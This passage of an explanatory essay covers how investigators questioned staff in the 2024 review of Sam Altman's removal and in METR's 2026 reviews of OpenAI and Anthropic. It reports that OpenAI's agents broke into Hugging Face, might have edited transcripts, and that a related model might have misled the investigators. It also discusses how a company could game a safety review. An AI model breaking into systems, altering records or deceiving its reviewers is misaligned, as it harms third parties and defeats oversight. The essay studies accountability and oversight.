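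OpenAI did not publish the evidence for these conclusions. The summary therefore left open whether Altman had misled the board about particular matters, a separate question from whether the board was obliged to dismiss him. Outside readers could not tell whom WilmerHale had asked about each allegation or whether anyone had contradicted Altman.

#### Did staff feel able to talk?

Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove Altman, said in 2024 that two executives had given the board screenshots and described a "toxic atmosphere". She also said employees feared retaliation if they opposed him. The exit agreements OpenAI still used at the time of the review gave former employees another reason to be careful.

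According to a 2026 investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in *The New Yorker*, WilmerHale gave its findings to Taylor and Summers orally and did not produce a written report. Some people told the reporters they had been uncomfortable sharing concerns about Altman because they doubted the inquiry would keep them anonymous. Others thought the investigators had focused too narrowly on the days around his removal.

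OpenAI directors Taylor and Summers defended the review in *The Economist* in May 2024, rejecting the former directors' criticisms and pointing to WilmerHale's findings. They said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" over months of almost daily contact with the company. They also noted how many employees had asked for him to return.

The staff letter is evidence that most employees wanted Altman back, but weaker evidence about whether he had been honest with the board, because most of them would have had no way to know. Their equity was also at stake, and many had to decide within hours while colleagues watched to see who signed. Employees who signed might later have found it awkward to criticise him in an interview. In the hypothetical, the committee should interview the engineers before anyone asks them to support the chief executive in public.

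#### What did the depositions and trial add?

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of the evidence public. In a deposition in October 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo before they removed Sam Altman as CEO. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it in a form designed to disappear because he feared it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the problems go away.

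Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever acknowledged that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved, and said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. A director who received the memo and then spoke to Murati might have counted two witnesses when, on some points, there was only one.

Some of Murati's own evidence was easier to check. She testified at the trial in spring 2026 that Altman had falsely told her the legal department did not think a new model needed to go before the company's safety board. The journalist Keach Hagey had reported in 2025 that Murati asked the company's top lawyer about this, and that he was confused about how Altman had got that impression. An investigator could question all three people separately and look for messages from the same week. Even if the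 lawyer confirmed that no such advice existed, Altman might have misunderstood a conversation, so the investigator would also need to find out what Altman had been told and by whom.

The trial did not settle whether Altman had been candid with the board, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The disclosures also do not prove that WilmerHale missed anything, since it may have heard the same allegations in 2024 and judged them insufficient. A published account of the main allegations, with the evidence for and against each, would have let employees and outsiders judge for themselves.

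### METR's reviews in 2026

In 2026, METR reviewed OpenAI and Anthropic, though it was not investigating wrongdoing by their executives. Its work shows how outsiders have recently questioned technical staff at AI companies and how much control the companies kept.

| Review | Staff evidence | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, August | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers | Could redact non-public information |
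| Misalignment risk at Anthropic, October | None beyond the company's internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but made no redactions |
| Pace of AI research at Anthropic, November | About 15 interviews, surveys and internal data | Could redact, and removed most of the most informative evidence |

#### At OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the incident on site at OpenAI (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They asked to speak with the researchers investigating it, mainly to learn how those researchers interpreted the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. They had planned to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back twice to address gaps in their drafts. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

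The return visits show why a first interview should seldom be the last. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts and ended with about 1,300. On the third visit, they learned that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was an agent's name, not a phase of a project as they had thought. Someone investigating a post-training team could easily misread a ticket name in the same way, which is a good reason to let engineers explain their own terms.

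Wijk and colleagues called the researchers they interviewed forthcoming. Their description of their on-site work does not mention promising those researchers confidentiality. Such a promise may have mattered little, because the researchers were explaining the conduct of AI agents and helping with their employer's own inquiry. An engineer who had to accuse the chief executive would need to know who could read the interview notes. The seven agreed questions also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation, so an interviewee's account of a management failure might have fallen outside what the visitors had agreed to examine.

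Even on the agreed questions, the investigators could not rule out several problems. Agents might have altered the message records or edited transcripts afterwards, although the investigators saw no successful attempt and thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the message board. A small share of the activity might have come from models they had not identified. They also had to analyse most of the data with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, other copies of which had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A committee that used the company's altered model to summarise engineers' interviews would have a similar problem. It should use a different developer's model, if any, and have people check the important passages.

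The investigators were also unusually open about their own incentives. They wrote that they knew they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. An auditor investigating the chief executive would be under even more pressure.

#### At Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a review's conclusions can depend on whether reviewers may question staff. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal risk report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its July models low, but they considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Reviewers who rely on a company's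 own document can find weak reasoning in it, but they cannot ask engineers what it omits.

Asking staff does not help much if the company chooses the questions. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered an earlier report from February, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR gave little weight because of its sample size and framing. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to about 17% of their colleagues could plausibly disagree. The survey would be even weaker evidence if the company had chosen people likely to agree.

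The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff asked their own questions for the November assessment. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

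Interviewees gave different explanations for Anthropic's faster progress. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The staff could all have answered honestly, because someone can do their own task much faster and still have to wait for a training run. Engineers who describe a hidden loyalty could likewise be right about the part they saw but misjudge its effect on the finished model.

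Access to private records let METR check one of Anthropic's public statements. In August, the company said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of its report, it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

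Readers could not check much of this reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify but defended them as commercially necessary, which is reasonable for training methods. METR was still able to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers knew where they had to trust METR's judgement. An auditor whose findings concern the chief executive would also need an agreement that lets independent directors, rather than management, decide what to redact.

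Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that it did so midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion on the subject. Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason, but a company with something to hide could also drop a check. In the hypothetical, the auditor should be able to report which interviews or records the company refused and when, because the company should have to explain a refusal that came the day after an engineer mentioned the chief executive.

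The assessors had ties to the company too. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review their work. Anthropic says independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that, in the new arrangement, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Working there makes it easier to talk to engineers, but anyone investigating executives should take interview notes on equipment the company does not manage.

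For its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR asked the company to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. METR said at the time that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. A chief executive who had secretly ordered a change to a model could complete such a checklist falsely, or have an employee who didn't know about the change complete it honestly.
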